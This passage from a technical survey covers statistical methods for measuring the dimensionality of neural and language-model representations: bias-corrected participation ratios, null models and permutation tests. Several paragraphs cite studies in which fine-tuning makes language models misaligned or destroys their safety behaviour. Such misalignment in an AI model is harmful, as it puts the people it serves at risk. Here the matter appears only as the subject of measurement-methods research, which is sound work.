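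Fitting better than an exponential is only weak evidence for a power law. In *The dynamics of neural codes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024), the power law fit better in 14 of 16 brain regions. A lognormal is much harder to exclude. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025), which examines weight matrices in attention layers, repeats the warning by Clauset and colleagues that no test can reliably separate a power law from a lognormal without exceptionally large datasets, and adopts the power law partly because of earlier work. Gauthaman and colleagues do not rule out a lognormal either, even with a range of nearly four orders of magnitude. The procedure also treats the observed values as independent, but eigenvalues of the same matrix repel each other, so its p-values are unreliable here.

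A simpler check is to vary the rank at which the fit starts. In synthetic data with little noise, Davidovich and Roudi found that the exponent stopped changing once the fit started where the true power law did. In the mouse recordings, the exponent stopped changing only when the fit started above rank 11, or never did, which suggests that the assumed curve or noise model was wrong.

Simulation is a stricter test for activations. A researcher can draw samples from several candidate population spectra, such as a single power law, a broken power law and a lognormal curve, with the same n and d as in the experiment, and run each sample through the same fitting code. If several candidates reproduce the observed eigenvalues equally well, the data do not establish that the population spectrum is a power law, even if the fitted slope is precise.

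## Which estimators correct the errors, and what do they leave uncorrected?

Most of the small-sample error in the participation ratio comes from terms that pair an input with itself. Leaving those terms out removes nearly all of the error and takes no more computation than the naive estimate. The effective rank has no equally simple correction.

### Leaving out the self-pairs

Chun and colleagues write the numerator and denominator of the participation ratio as averages of products of four entries of the activation matrix. Let x_iα be the entry in row i and column α. The numerator averages x_iα² x_jβ² over all rows i and j and all columns α and β, and the denominator averages x_iα x_jα x_iβ x_jβ over the same indices. When i and j differ, the rows are independent, so the expected product factors into one expectation per row, as in the population formula. This factoring fails when i = j,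 so the estimator averages only over pairs of distinct rows.

Summing over the columns turns the products into dot products. If G_ij is the dot product of rows i and j, the estimate for uncentred data is

(average of G_ii G_jj over i ≠ j) / (average of G_ij² over i ≠ j).

The numerator's expected value is (tr C)² and the denominator's is tr C², whether or not the activations are Gaussian. With the activations in a matrix X, the calculation takes three lines of Python:

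```
G = X @ X.T
s = (G.diagonal() ** 2).sum()
D = (G.trace() ** 2 - s) / ((G ** 2).sum() - s)
```

Suppose 200 inputs all have length 1 and the true participation ratio is 300. The 39,800 pairs of different inputs add about 133 to the sum of squared dot products, and the 200 self-pairs add 200. The naive estimate is 40,000/333, or about 120. The corrected estimate leaves out the self-pairs and is 39,800/133, or about 300. Unlike the naive estimate, it can exceed the number of inputs.

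For rows of equal length, the correction reduces to (n − 1) × naive / (n − naive), which a reader can apply to a published value. The correction also magnifies random error. In this example, a one-unit change in the naive estimate changes the corrected estimate by about six units.

The estimator takes about as long to compute as the naive one. The centred version needs a sum over sets of four distinct rows, and a direct loop would run through about 10¹² combinations for 1,000 inputs. Chun and colleagues avoid this loop by summing over all combinations and then subtracting those that repeat a row, as the code above does for two rows.

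Centring needs more care, because subtracting the sample mean makes every row depend on all the others. If a researcher centres 20 inputs first and then runs the three lines above, a true value of 300 comes out at about 164. With 200 inputs the error is below 1%. The full estimator instead corrects for the mean with three more averages over distinct rows:

- numerator: average of G_ii G_jj − 2 × average of G_ii G_jl + average of G_ij G_lr
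- denominator: average of G_ij² − 2 × average of G_ij G_jl + average of G_ij G_lr

The PyPI documentation for the authors' code, *Sample-size invariant measure of dimensionality*, warns users not to centre the data first because this would break the correction. This is true of the short formula, but the full formula gives the same result with or without centring, because adding the same vector to every row, as subtracting the sample mean does, doesn't change its result.

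The package's default setting matters more for language models. It corrects for unrecorded neurons as well as for rows, so it estimates the dimension of a hypothetical layer with infinitely many columns. For a layer with 4,096 columns and a true value of 300, the default estimate is about 324. A researcher who reads every hidden dimension should use the version that corrects only for rows. If the inputs are a fixed benchmark rather than an unlimited supply of text, the package has a separate function for samples from a finite population.

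### The remaining bias and the tests

Both averages are unbiased, but their ratio is not, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the remaining bias. For Gaussian data with 4,096 dimensions, 200 inputs and an i-th eigenvalue proportional to 1/i, the formula gives a bias of about +0.6 on a true value of 48, compared with about −9 for the naive estimator. Their variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 5 for the same case, so after the correction, random variation contributes more error than bias does. With 300 equal eigenvalues, the standard deviation would be about 3, because no single direction dominates the result.

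Chun and colleagues tested the corrected estimator on synthetic data with a true dimension of 50. They varied the number of inputs with the number of neurons fixed at 100, and the number of neurons with the number of inputs fixed at 200. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 across wide ranges, with a slight bias at the smallest sizes. The test provides little evidence about noise because, as they define the data, each entry has a signal variance of 50 and a noise variance of only 0.2.

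For real data the true dimension is unknown, so the researchers checked whether estimates from part of a dataset agreed with estimates from the whole. In four sets of brain recordings, from mice, macaques and humans, the corrected estimate changed least as they removed images or neurons. For Llama 3, they used 483 sentences in each of nine languages and drew 50 random subsets at each sample size. At the last layer, the average corrected estimate stayed nearly constant as the sample shrank, while the naive one fell. With a tenth of the sentences, the corrected estimate still showed the finer differences between layers, but the naive one did not.

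This kind of stability shows that the estimate no longer depends on n, but since every subset comes from the same 483 sentences, it does not show that those sentences represent the language.

### Removing noise with repeated measurements

With two measurements of the same inputs, an estimator can also remove noise. Let xᵢ and yᵢ be the two measured rows for input i, with independent noise. The expected value of their dot product xᵢ · yᵢ is the squared length of the noise-free row, so the dot product can replace G_ii in the numerator. In the denominator, (xᵢ · yⱼ)(xⱼ · yᵢ) can replace G_ij² because it uses each noisy row only once. Pospisil and Pillow used this product for the mouse recordings.

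Chun and colleagues' printed formula squares xᵢ · yⱼ instead, so it uses each of two noisy rows twice. This works if the noise is independent from column to column and the calculation also leaves out coincident columns, but it fails when columns share noise. For example, suppose the signal has ten equal directions, each spread over many columns, and noise with 25% of the signal's total variance is added along one of them. The true value is 10, the uncorrected population value is 7.4, and the squared version gives about 4.7, which is even further off. The product that uses each row once gives 10 on average.

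The split-half correction that Oskin used uses the same idea. Let xᵢ and yᵢ be token i's average activations over the two halves of the contexts. After centring each half, the cross-covariance matrix M is the average of xᵢyᵢᵀ over tokens, and the participation ratio is computed from the eigenvalues of (M + Mᵀ)/2. Independent noise adds nothing to M on average, but the self-pairs remain.

Kay and colleagues compared noise-correction methods in simulations of ten units with a known covariance. Split-half covariance gave nearly the same eigenvalues as estimating the noise covariance and subtracting it. With few stimuli, both methods still gave eigenvalues that were more uneven than the true ones, so estimates corrected for noise also need correction for sample size.

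A language model computes identical activations each time it processes the same text, so the repeats have to differ. They can be separate sets of contexts for the same word, two sampled answers to the same prompt, or two paraphrases of the same request. Using paraphrases removes the effect of wording, so they are unsuitable for studying how the model represents wording. Two training runs with different seeds can't serve as repeats, because their hidden dimensions don't correspond and dot products between them have no clear meaning.

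### Error bars without repeated rows

The bootstrap brings back the bias that the estimator removes. A bootstrap sample omits a given row with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37%, and contains copies of other rows instead. The estimator treats these copies as distinct inputs because they occupy different positions in the resampled matrix. With 200 inputs and a true value of 300, the corrected estimate would average about 120 on bootstrap samples, the same as the naive estimate on the original data.

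This kind of problem also occurs in regression. *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) shows that bootstrapping biases ridge regression, a method that pulls coefficients towards zero, even when there is only one coefficient. In that case, the bias arises because the predictor's variance changes between resamples.

Drawing random halves of the inputs without replacement avoids the duplicate rows that a bootstrap creates. When individual rows cause most of the random error, the standard deviation across halves is roughly the standard error of the full-sample estimate. A bootstrap can also work if the code tracks which original row each copy came from and leaves out pairs of copies of the same row.

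### Curves, estimated spectra and shrinkage

The naive estimate flattens as n grows, well before it reaches the true value, so the plateau that many researchers look for can mislead them. With a true participation ratio of 300, doubling the sample from 2,000 to 4,000 inputs raises the naive estimate only from 261 to 279, which is easy to mistake for convergence.

Extrapolating the participation ratio works better when 1/(naive estimate) is plotted against 1/n, because the bias law makes this plot a straight line that meets the vertical axis at 1/D. For example, naive estimates of 75 from 100 inputs and 120 from 200 inputs give an intercept of 1/300, so D is estimated as 300. Leaving out the self-pairs gives nearly the same answer. Other measures have no such general line, so extending a fitted curve beyond the data is a guess.

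Estimating the whole population spectrum would correct every measure at once. Ledoit and Wolf do this with their QuEST function, which calculates the sample eigenvalues that a candidate list of population eigenvalues should produce for the given n and d. An optimiser adjusts the list until the predicted sample eigenvalues are as close as possible to the observed ones. Ledoit and Wolf prove that the mean squared error of the estimated eigenvalues tends to zero as n and d grow together.

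The proof requires independent rows and population eigenvalues that stay between two fixed positive numbers. Activations may violate both conditions, especially in middle layers where one direction holds nearly all the variance. The proof also bounds only the average absolute error, so estimates of very small eigenvalues may still have large relative errors. Before relying on the method, a researcher should test it on simulated data with a similar spectrum and the same n and d.

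Shrinkage is designed instead to improve the estimated covariance matrix. Linear shrinkage replaces the sample covariance S with (1 − ρ)S + ρ(tr S/d)I, where ρ is between 0 and 1 and I is the identity matrix. This pulls all the eigenvalues towards their mean and has the same effect on their shares as adding isotropic noise. Setting ρ to 0.2 matches the earlier example of 25% noise, which raised an effective rank of 10 to 55.

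Ledoit and Wolf's nonlinear shrinkage keeps the sample eigenvectors and estimates the population variance along each one. Variances along any full set of perpendicular axes are at least as even as the population eigenvalues, so perfect nonlinear shrinkage would still overestimate the participation ratio and effective rank, or at best get them right. In simulations by Kay and colleagues, linear shrinkage brought the eigenvalues closer to their true values by counteracting the spread that a small sample causes. How far linear shrinkage overshoots or undershoots depends on the data.

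### Why the effective rank is harder to correct

The distinct-row method works for whole-number powers of the covariance. Two distinct rows give an unbiased estimate of tr C², and three give an unbiased estimate of tr C³ through the product G_ij G_jl G_li. The entropy in the effective rank contains a logarithm, which no finite number of such products can reproduce. No other estimator of this entropy can be exactly unbiased for every distribution either, because the expected value of anything computed from n independent inputs is a polynomial in the probabilities of the possible inputs, and entropy is not a polynomial.

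*The Geometry of Saturation* (Gupta, 2026) derives a large-sample expansion of the bias in the effective rank, which still allows an approximate correction in principle. The leading term shrinks as 1/n, but its coefficient depends on the entire population spectrum, so the bias cannot be corrected from the measured effective rank and n alone. For r equal eigenvalues, the expansion predicts that the measured effective rank is too low by about (r² − 1)/(2n). With r = 300 and 3,000 inputs, this is 15, in line with Page's formula. With 200 inputs, the expansion predicts an effective rank of 75, while Page's formula gives 143, so the expansion fails at the sample sizes where a correction matters most.

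*Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) reports the measured effective rank alongside that of Gaussian samples with the same n and d. The Gaussian value shows how much unevenness sampling alone would create in the spectrum if all directions had equal variance, but it does not estimate the true effective rank.

The corrected participation ratio provides a lower bound on the effective rank, because the population effective rank is never smaller than the population participation ratio. If the corrected ratio is 300 and a naive estimate of the effective rank is 180, that estimate is almost certainly too low. The bound can be far below the true value. For the 1/i spectrum, the participation ratio is 48 and the effective rank is 431.

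### Nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally, even on a curved surface. Points on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1 but a participation ratio of 2. TwoNN, a popular estimator of intrinsic dimension, divides the distance from each point to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest, and takes the logarithm. The estimate is one divided by the average of these logarithms. In ten dimensions the second neighbour is typically about 10% further away than the first, and in 1,000 dimensions about 0.1%.

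Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that estimates from TwoNN and related methods fall further below the true intrinsic dimension as it increases. They also dispute the common defence that the estimates are lower bounds and still allow valid comparisons between layers. Most network layers are Lipschitz maps, which stretch distances by at most a fixed factor and cannot increase intrinsic dimension. Yet published estimates usually rise in the early layers, so they cannot be following the true value, even with a constant bias.

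The true dimension of a language model's representations is zero, because a finite vocabulary allows only a countable set of finite texts, and a countable set of points has dimension zero. Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and the estimates still rose in the early layers. They rose because distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which moved their ratios towards one and so raised the estimated dimension. The curves closely resembled those of the eigenvalues' entropy, and Schulte and Rügamer suggest reading both as measures of how widely variance spreads across directions.

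The argument rules out reading these estimates as intrinsic dimension in the strict sense, which concerns the limit of ever smaller distances. They may still reflect a real change across layers at the distances a sample can resolve. For example, a long, very thin ribbon looks like a line until a layer stretches its width, although its intrinsic dimension is 2 throughout. Even if the estimates do reflect such a change, they can't be used to check the participation ratio's accuracy.

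Noise biases nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension upward. In a simulation by Chun and colleagues, TwoNN greatly overestimated the local dimension of noisy data. They recovered the true value by applying their noise-corrected estimator within small neighbourhoods, each of which needs at least four points.

### Errors in the sample itself

The distinct-row estimator assumes that different rows are independent, but tokens from the same text are not. In the earlier example of 100 texts with 100 tokens each, tokens from the same text shared half of their variance, and the true participation ratio was 300. Removing the self-pairs raises the naive estimate only from 169 to 172, because different tokens from the same text still overlap more than independent rows would.

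Recomputing the estimate on random subsets of tokens would not reveal this error, because the share of pairs of tokens from the same text stays constant on average and the estimate remains near 172. Subsampling whole texts does reveal it, because the estimate falls to about 121 with 50 texts. If the researcher knows which tokens come from the same text, leaving out every such pair removes this bias. The same change works for prompts built from known templates, but not for unidentified near-duplicates.

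Extreme activations can make the corrected estimate worse than the naive one. In the earlier example of 999 ordinary tokens and one of length 100, the naive estimate was 1.2. The corrected estimate is about 6,300, although the tokens occupy only 301 directions. The long token raises the numerator through its pairs with all the others, but adds nothing to the denominator because no other token shares its direction. Adding a second long token in the same direction lowers the corrected estimate to 1.2, which is about the population value when one token in 1,000 is this long. The researcher has to decide whether to include such tokens in the measurement.

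Weighting can partly correct for an unrepresentative sample of prompts. Chun and colleagues multiply each row's contribution by its share in the intended population divided by its share in the sample. If 160 of 200 prompts are prose and 40 are code, but the intended mix is half and half, each prose prompt gets a weight of 0.625 and each code prompt 2.5. The weighted sample is then worth only about 128 equally weighted prompts. The method requires known proportions and examples of every kind of input, because weighting cannot recover how the model represents code if the sample contains none.

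## What should an observed change be compared with?

A corrected estimator removes known errors from a participation ratio, but it cannot explain why the ratio differs between two checkpoints. Explaining the difference requires a null model, which predicts the values the measure would take if the effect of interest were absent. A researcher rejects the null model when the observed value falls outside the predicted range. A result can easily reject a null model of independent noise and still be no larger than the difference between two runs of the same training recipe.

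The table lists seven null models from weakest to strongest. Those lower in the table keep more of the real experiment intact, so rejecting them rules out more alternative explanations.

| Null model | Keeps | Varies | Rejecting it shows that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | n, d and the average variance | Every value | The activations have some structure |
| Shuffled columns | The values in each dimension | Which values share a row | Dimensions are correlated, or rows differ in length |
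| Random weights | Architecture, tokenizer and inputs | All the weights | Training changed the spectrum |
| Random drift | The size of the change | Its direction | The change favours some directions |
| Shuffled labels | The activations | Which input has which label | The activations are related to the label |
| Second seed | Data and training method | Data order or initial weights | The difference exceeds run-to-run variation |
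| Benign control | Method, prompts and amount of data | The content of the training answers | The content matters |

### Independent noise

The Marchenko–Pastur law describes independent rows whose dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Language activations don't meet these conditions even before training. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, ran 243 sentences through networks with the GPT-2 small architecture and random weights. With 768 equal and independent dimensions, the bias law predicts a naive participation ratio of about 185. The untrained networks had a ratio of 83 after the first layer and 62 after the last. Sentences share words and contexts, and some of that structure remains in the activations even when the weights are random.

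Ettori and colleagues argue that the law suits language models because layer normalisation centres the activations and the dimensions are only weakly correlated. But normalisation acts on one token's vector at a time, so it doesn't stop two dimensions from rising and falling together across tokens. Many weak correlations can also produce a large eigenvalue. If 4,096 dimensions each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.05, the largest population eigenvalue is about 206, compared with a noise edge of 9.14 for 1,000 inputs.

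Their detector, EigenTrack, computes 22 spectral features from a sliding window of recent tokens, including two distances between the observed eigenvalues and the Marchenko–Pastur law. A small recurrent network, trained on labelled examples, then classifies the answer as factual or as a hallucination, meaning false or unsupported content. Across seven models, its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen hallucination higher than a randomly chosen factual answer, ranged from 0.82 to 0.94. Like the misstated threshold discussed earlier, a poor fit between the law and the activations would not undermine these AUROC values, so interpreting the distances requires separate evidence.

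Ettori and colleagues also found that hallucinated text stays closer to the law, and they interpret this as the representation drifting towards noise. This interpretation is doubtful for short windows. With 30 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, the law predicts 30 nearly equal eigenvalues, the largest only about 1.4 times the smallest, so distance from the law mostly measures how uneven the spectrum is. A passage with more varied words could be closer to the law without being false.

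To produce hallucinations, the researchers paired a passage with an unrelated question, and a larger model checked the answers. The detector may therefore recognise a mismatch between question and passage instead of false content. A stronger test would compare the model's right and wrong answers to answerable questions only.

The distances from the law also account for only part of the accuracy. On LLaMA-7B, the best set of three features reached an AUROC of 0.79, the worst set 0.70, and all 22 features together 0.89.

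*Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026) treats eigenvalues above the noise edge as carrying causal information. Its evidence is that the compression method described earlier preserves accuracy. But the method retrains the network after each cut, so the network can recover information that the cut removed. A comparison with the same number of randomly chosen directions and the same retraining would test whether the choice of directions matters.

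### Shuffled columns

Parallel analysis, which Horn proposed in 1965, builds a null from the data. In the version that Buja and Eyuboglu introduced in 1992, the researcher shuffles the values within each column separately. This preserves each dimension's variance and extreme values but leaves only chance correlations between dimensions. An eigenvalue counts as signal if it exceeds most of the corresponding eigenvalues from the shuffled copies.

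Shuffling each column gives a better null than assuming equal noise, but it can be too strict or too lenient. Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, proved that this method detects large components and misses smaller ones in certain models. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) describes shadowing, in which a very strong signal hides weaker ones. Shuffling breaks up the strong signal but leaves its variance in the columns, which raises the null eigenvalues. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and one strong direction adds another 1 to each of 4,096 dimensions. With 1,000 inputs, the edge of the shuffled spectrum rises from 9.14 to about 18.3, and a second real direction with a sample eigenvalue of 15 falls below it.

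Rows with unequal norms cause the opposite error. Shuffling spreads the large values of a high-norm row over all the rows, so no row of the null has a norm as large as that of the original row. *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (2020) shows that this lowers the leading eigenvalues of the null, and that parallel analysis can then find many components in pure noise. The paper's method instead flips the signs of entries at random, which keeps each large value in its row. Activation matrices that contain massive tokens are prone to this error.

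Parallel analysis also depends on the choice of axes, although the eigenvalues of the data do not. In the earlier toy example, both variances are 2.5 and the eigenvalues are 4 and 1. With many inputs, shuffling the values within each column gives two null eigenvalues near 2.5, so the 4 looks like signal. If the researcher first rotates the data onto its eigenvectors, the columns have variances of 4 and 1, and shuffling gives null eigenvalues near 4 and 1. The 4 then no longer looks like signal, although the rotation has not changed the spectrum.

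In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) rotated the hidden coordinates of language models and adjusted the weights to leave the output unchanged. In a test that kept the spectrum identical, parallel analysis selected a different number of components for 1,141 of 1,200 texts. Its count can therefore depend on the choice of coordinates, even though that choice has no effect on what the model does.

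### Random weights and random drifts

Much of the structure in a model's representations can come from the inputs and the architecture, and a network with random weights shows how much. In *SAEBench* (2025), simple classifiers trained on activations reached 84% accuracy on a random network and 94% on the trained one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that features extracted from random networks can score almost as well for interpretability as those from trained networks.

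The reference also affects how we interpret a result. In Parra's models trained on English stories, the participation ratio rose with depth to about 26, which looks like expansion compared with earlier layers but is compression compared with the untrained networks. For a claim about post-training, the model before post-training is a more useful reference than a random network, because pretraining has already changed the spectrum.

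A random drift, which has the same size as the observed change but points in random directions, can also change the participation ratio. If each input's activation moves independently and the movements add 25% to the total variance, the ratio rises by about 56%, as it does with isotropic noise. If a fine-tuned model's ratio rises by 20% after a drift of that size, the rise is smaller than random movement would produce. A shift that is the same for every input would leave the ratio unchanged, so the researcher has to state which kind of random drift the null hypothesis uses.

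*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) applies a similar null hypothesis to weights. If fine-tuning changed the weights in random directions, safety should decline gradually. The paper cites evidence that changing a specific 3% of the weights destroys safety, whereas changing a random 3% has almost no effect. This rejects the hypothesis of random updates, but training on any dataset follows gradients, which favour some directions. Showing that harmful data produce a distinctive change requires comparing it with the changes that other data produce.

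### Labels, seeds and benign controls

Shuffling labels tests whether a pattern depends on what the labels record, such as which inputs are harmful. The shuffled units must be independent of each other, so if a study has four versions of each prompt, all four must be shuffled together. The same rule applies to training runs, because measurements from one run are not independent. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) therefore shuffles whole training trajectories to compare training objectives.

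The number of runs limits how strong such evidence can be. Parra trained five models on stories and compared them with three untrained, randomly initialised models. On two brain-recording benchmarks, every trained model scored higher than every untrained one. Eight models can be divided into groups of five and three in only 56 ways, so even this perfect separation gives a two-sided p-value of 2/56, or 0.036, however many prompts each model is measured on.

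In a post-training study, running a second seed usually means repeating the fine-tuning from the same base model with a different data order. Both the spectrum and the behaviour under study can vary between seeds. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein in which only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently across seeds.

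A benign control is the strongest null in the table because it repeats almost the whole experiment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) pairs nearly all its harmful datasets with controls that have the same prompts, domain and format but different answers. Nghiem and colleagues used such a control and a random drift of matched size to study misalignment drift. The behaviour of control models should also be tested, because a control may not be harmless. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a Ministral model fine-tuned on secure code had a misalignment shift of 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090, so using that run as a harmless reference would hide a real effect.

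### When the null is miscalibrated

A null can describe the right situation but predict the wrong range of values. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, had four models play 144 simple two-player games. At each layer, they measured the angle between a direction that separates the model's choices and a direction that tracks the payoff incentive. Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space should be about 90° apart. But incentives and choices were correlated across games, so when the researchers shuffled both sets of labels together, the median angle was near 55°. An angle of 60° would suggest alignment if compared with 90°, but it is wider than the median angle for the shuffled labels.

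The width of the null also differed between layers. It was widest where the participation ratio was lowest, with rank correlations between −0.78 and −0.98 in the different models. A short calculation explains this. Suppose a researcher averages centred activations after multiplying each by a shuffled label. The resulting direction behaves like a Gaussian vector whose covariance is proportional to C, the covariance of the activations. For two independent directions of this kind, u and v,

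average of cos²(u, v) ≈ tr C² / (tr C)² = 1/D,

where D is the participation ratio. The cosine therefore has a standard deviation of about 1/√D. If D is 100, this is 0.1, and an angle of 60°, whose cosine is 0.5, is five standard deviations from 90°. If D is 10, the same angle is only 1.6 standard deviations away.

Ferraz and colleagues therefore drew 200 new permutations at every layer. The same precaution applies to checkpoints. If fine-tuning lowers the participation ratio, random directions become more aligned, and a researcher using a fixed threshold would find new structure that the labels don't explain.

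Shuffling can also leave much of the tested pattern in place. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) examined steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, in *STEERCHECK*. They built one by averaging the differences between activations on 128 pairs of contrasting examples. To get null directions for comparison, they reversed the signs of randomly chosen differences and averaged again. These directions had no consistent relation to the label, but 25.3% had a cosine above 0.5 with the original vector. The cosine's standard deviation was 0.577, compared with 0.014 for directions drawn uniformly from the whole space.

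This happens because the differences already lie largely along one line. Reversing half of them shortens their average, but once it is rescaled to the original length, it still points largely in the original direction or its opposite. Luo and colleagues show that the spread of the cosine is roughly the root-mean-square component of the differences along the original vector, divided by their root-mean-square length. The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more pairs does not solve the problem.

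The shuffled test can still be valid if the two members of each pair are interchangeable under the null, but it does not easily distinguish the original vector from close copies of it. Four of the 320 shuffled directions had a larger effect than the original, and all four had a cosine similarity above 0.80 with it. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting these similarities with the p-value.

The number of permutations also matters, because the smallest possible p-value with B permutations is 1/(B + 1). Luo and colleagues first used 100 permutations for each of three null families. The Holm correction for multiple tests multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, so their lowest possible corrected p-value was 3/101, or 0.0297. Even the largest effect would have missed their threshold of 0.01, so they used 320 permutations in the main test. Testing four spectral measures at 32 layers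 involves 128 tests, which require at least 2,559 permutations for a corrected p-value to reach 0.05.

Finally, researchers have to repeat every choice that depended on the data when they compute the null distribution. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, looked for a direction that orders social roles from individuals to institutions. The evidence for the ordering was weaker when they rebuilt the direction after each shuffle than when they kept the original, and the tests with rebuilt directions were not significant. Similarly, a researcher who picks the layer with the largest change should pick the largest change again in every shuffled dataset.

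### Did the participation ratio change between two checkpoints?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether fine-tuning on harmful advice changes the participation ratio. Before looking at results, the researcher chooses the layer, token position and prompts, and makes the text and formatting identical for both checkpoints. If the researcher excludes a prompt for one checkpoint, they must exclude it for the other. A second comparison on plain text checks for effects of chat formatting.

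The researcher then applies the estimator that leaves out self-pairs to each checkpoint, using the version that corrects for centring and for rows only. If the ratio rises from 120 to 138, its natural logarithm increases by ln(138/120), or about 0.14. Logarithms make proportional changes comparable between layers with different starting values.

To estimate the sampling error, the researcher calculates the change on many random halves of the prompts. Both checkpoints must use the same half each time, because an unusual prompt often affects both estimates in the same direction. If each estimate has an error of 5% and the errors have a correlation of 0.8, pairing the prompts reduces the error of the difference from 7.1% to 3.2%. Ferraz and colleagues paired games in this way when they compared a base model with its instruction-tuned version. Each random split should keep prompts from the same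 template together.

If the standard error is 0.03, a change of 0.14 is clearly larger than prompt sampling would explain. But it comes from only one pair of checkpoints, so the researcher repeats the fine-tuning with five seeds. As a benign control, the researcher also fine-tunes the original model with five seeds on sound advice that answers the same questions. The table gives invented results, each calculated as log(ratio after fine-tuning / ratio before fine-tuning).

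| Training data | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.116 |
| Sound advice | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.086 |

Fine-tuning on harmful advice raises the participation ratio by about 12% on average, and a t-test across the five runs gives a p-value of 0.0037. But fine-tuning on sound advice raises it by about 9%. The difference is about 3%, with a 95% interval from −2.5% to 8.9%. The data support the claim that this kind of fine-tuning expands the representation, but they don't show that harmful content expands it more. Without the sound-advice control, a researcher would probably have attributed the whole 12% to the harm.

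The p-value of 0.0037 holds only if the researcher planned this one test. If it was the smallest of 24 p-values, from three measures at eight layers, the Holm correction multiplies it by 24, giving 0.09. Parra avoided choosing a favourable layer by deciding in advance to use the average brain-alignment score over all twelve layers. Another option is to test a run of neighbouring layers as a unit. *In Machina N400* (2025), a study of how a model processes implausible sentence endings, used this method and found one significant run, from layer 18 to layer 30. A significant run is evidence of an effect somewhere within it, but doesn't establish an effect at every layer.

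### Why swapping checkpoint labels tests something else

A seemingly simpler test swaps the two checkpoints' activations for a random half of the prompts, recalculates the difference in participation ratio, and repeats this many times. The test is valid if swapping the checkpoint labels does not change the joint distribution of the data. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) states this assumption for a related test on model outputs, whose null hypothesis is that two whole distributions are equal.

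Equal dimension is a much weaker condition. If one checkpoint's activations vary equally along 50 directions and the other's vary equally along 50 different ones, both have a participation ratio of 50. After the swaps, each group is a mixture of the two with a ratio near 100, so the null distribution is computed from groups that resemble neither checkpoint.

A shift in the mean can make the test reject too easily. Suppose both checkpoints have the same spectrum, with eigenvalues proportional to 1/i and a ratio of 48, but fine-tuning adds a constant vector whose squared length is four times the total variance. Centring each checkpoint separately removes this vector. But swapping the labels mixes shifted and unshifted activations in each group, and the difference between them becomes one dominant direction. The two groups' ratios both fall to about 3.9 and typically differ by much less than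 one. With 200 prompts, sampling error alone can separate the original estimates by several units, so a chance difference would look highly significant.

Centring each checkpoint before swapping removes this problem but not the one caused by different directions. Karasan cites a more general fix from Chung and Romano, which is to divide the difference by its estimated standard error, both in the real data and after every shuffle. This makes many permutation tests valid in large samples, even when the distributions differ in other ways. The interval from random halves of the prompts is simpler, because it estimates the change in dimension directly and doesn't require the two checkpoints to be alike in any other respect.

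## Does post-training expand or compress representations?

Li and colleagues report that it does both. Effective rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), then fell steadily during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They measured this in Tülu 3.1, an open 8-billion-parameter chat model that the research institute AI2 built from Llama-3.1-8B by applying the three stages in that order.

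### The pattern in pretraining

Li and colleagues ran 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens through each checkpoint. They took the last token's activation at the last layer, then computed the effective rank and the decay exponent of the covariance.

They first applied this method to the pretraining of OLMo-2 and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and found three phases. In the "warmup" phase, the effective rank collapses and the model produces repetitive text. In the "entropy-seeking" phase, the rank grows two- to threefold, and the model's predictions increasingly match the frequencies of short word sequences in its training data. In the "compression-seeking" phase, variance concentrates in the leading directions, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rises sharply.

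A small linear model trained to predict classes went through the same phases. The compression disappeared when all classes were equally common, or when the model had about as many dimensions as classes. Language models meet both conditions for compression, because some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions, d.

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, found a similar rise and fall in models with 254 million parameters, again using 15,000 last-token activations. The timing and size of the changes differed between layers, and each training condition had only one full run. Cheng and colleagues did not study post-training.

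### The behaviour linked to each stage

Li and colleagues suggest that SFT expands the representation because the model memorises its instruction examples, which makes it less robust on other data. To test this, they took checkpoints from different points in OLMo-2-1B's pretraining and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. With more pretraining, the fine-tuned models fitted held-out Anthropic-HH conversations better, but their loss on another dataset, AlpacaFarm, levelled off or worsened slightly.

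Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same checkpoints on AlpacaFarm and had another language model compare their answers with those of the Anthropic-HH versions. The Anthropic-HH versions' win rate fell from 14% to 9% as pretraining went on. They conclude that heavily pretrained models, which had a higher effective rank, are more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data.

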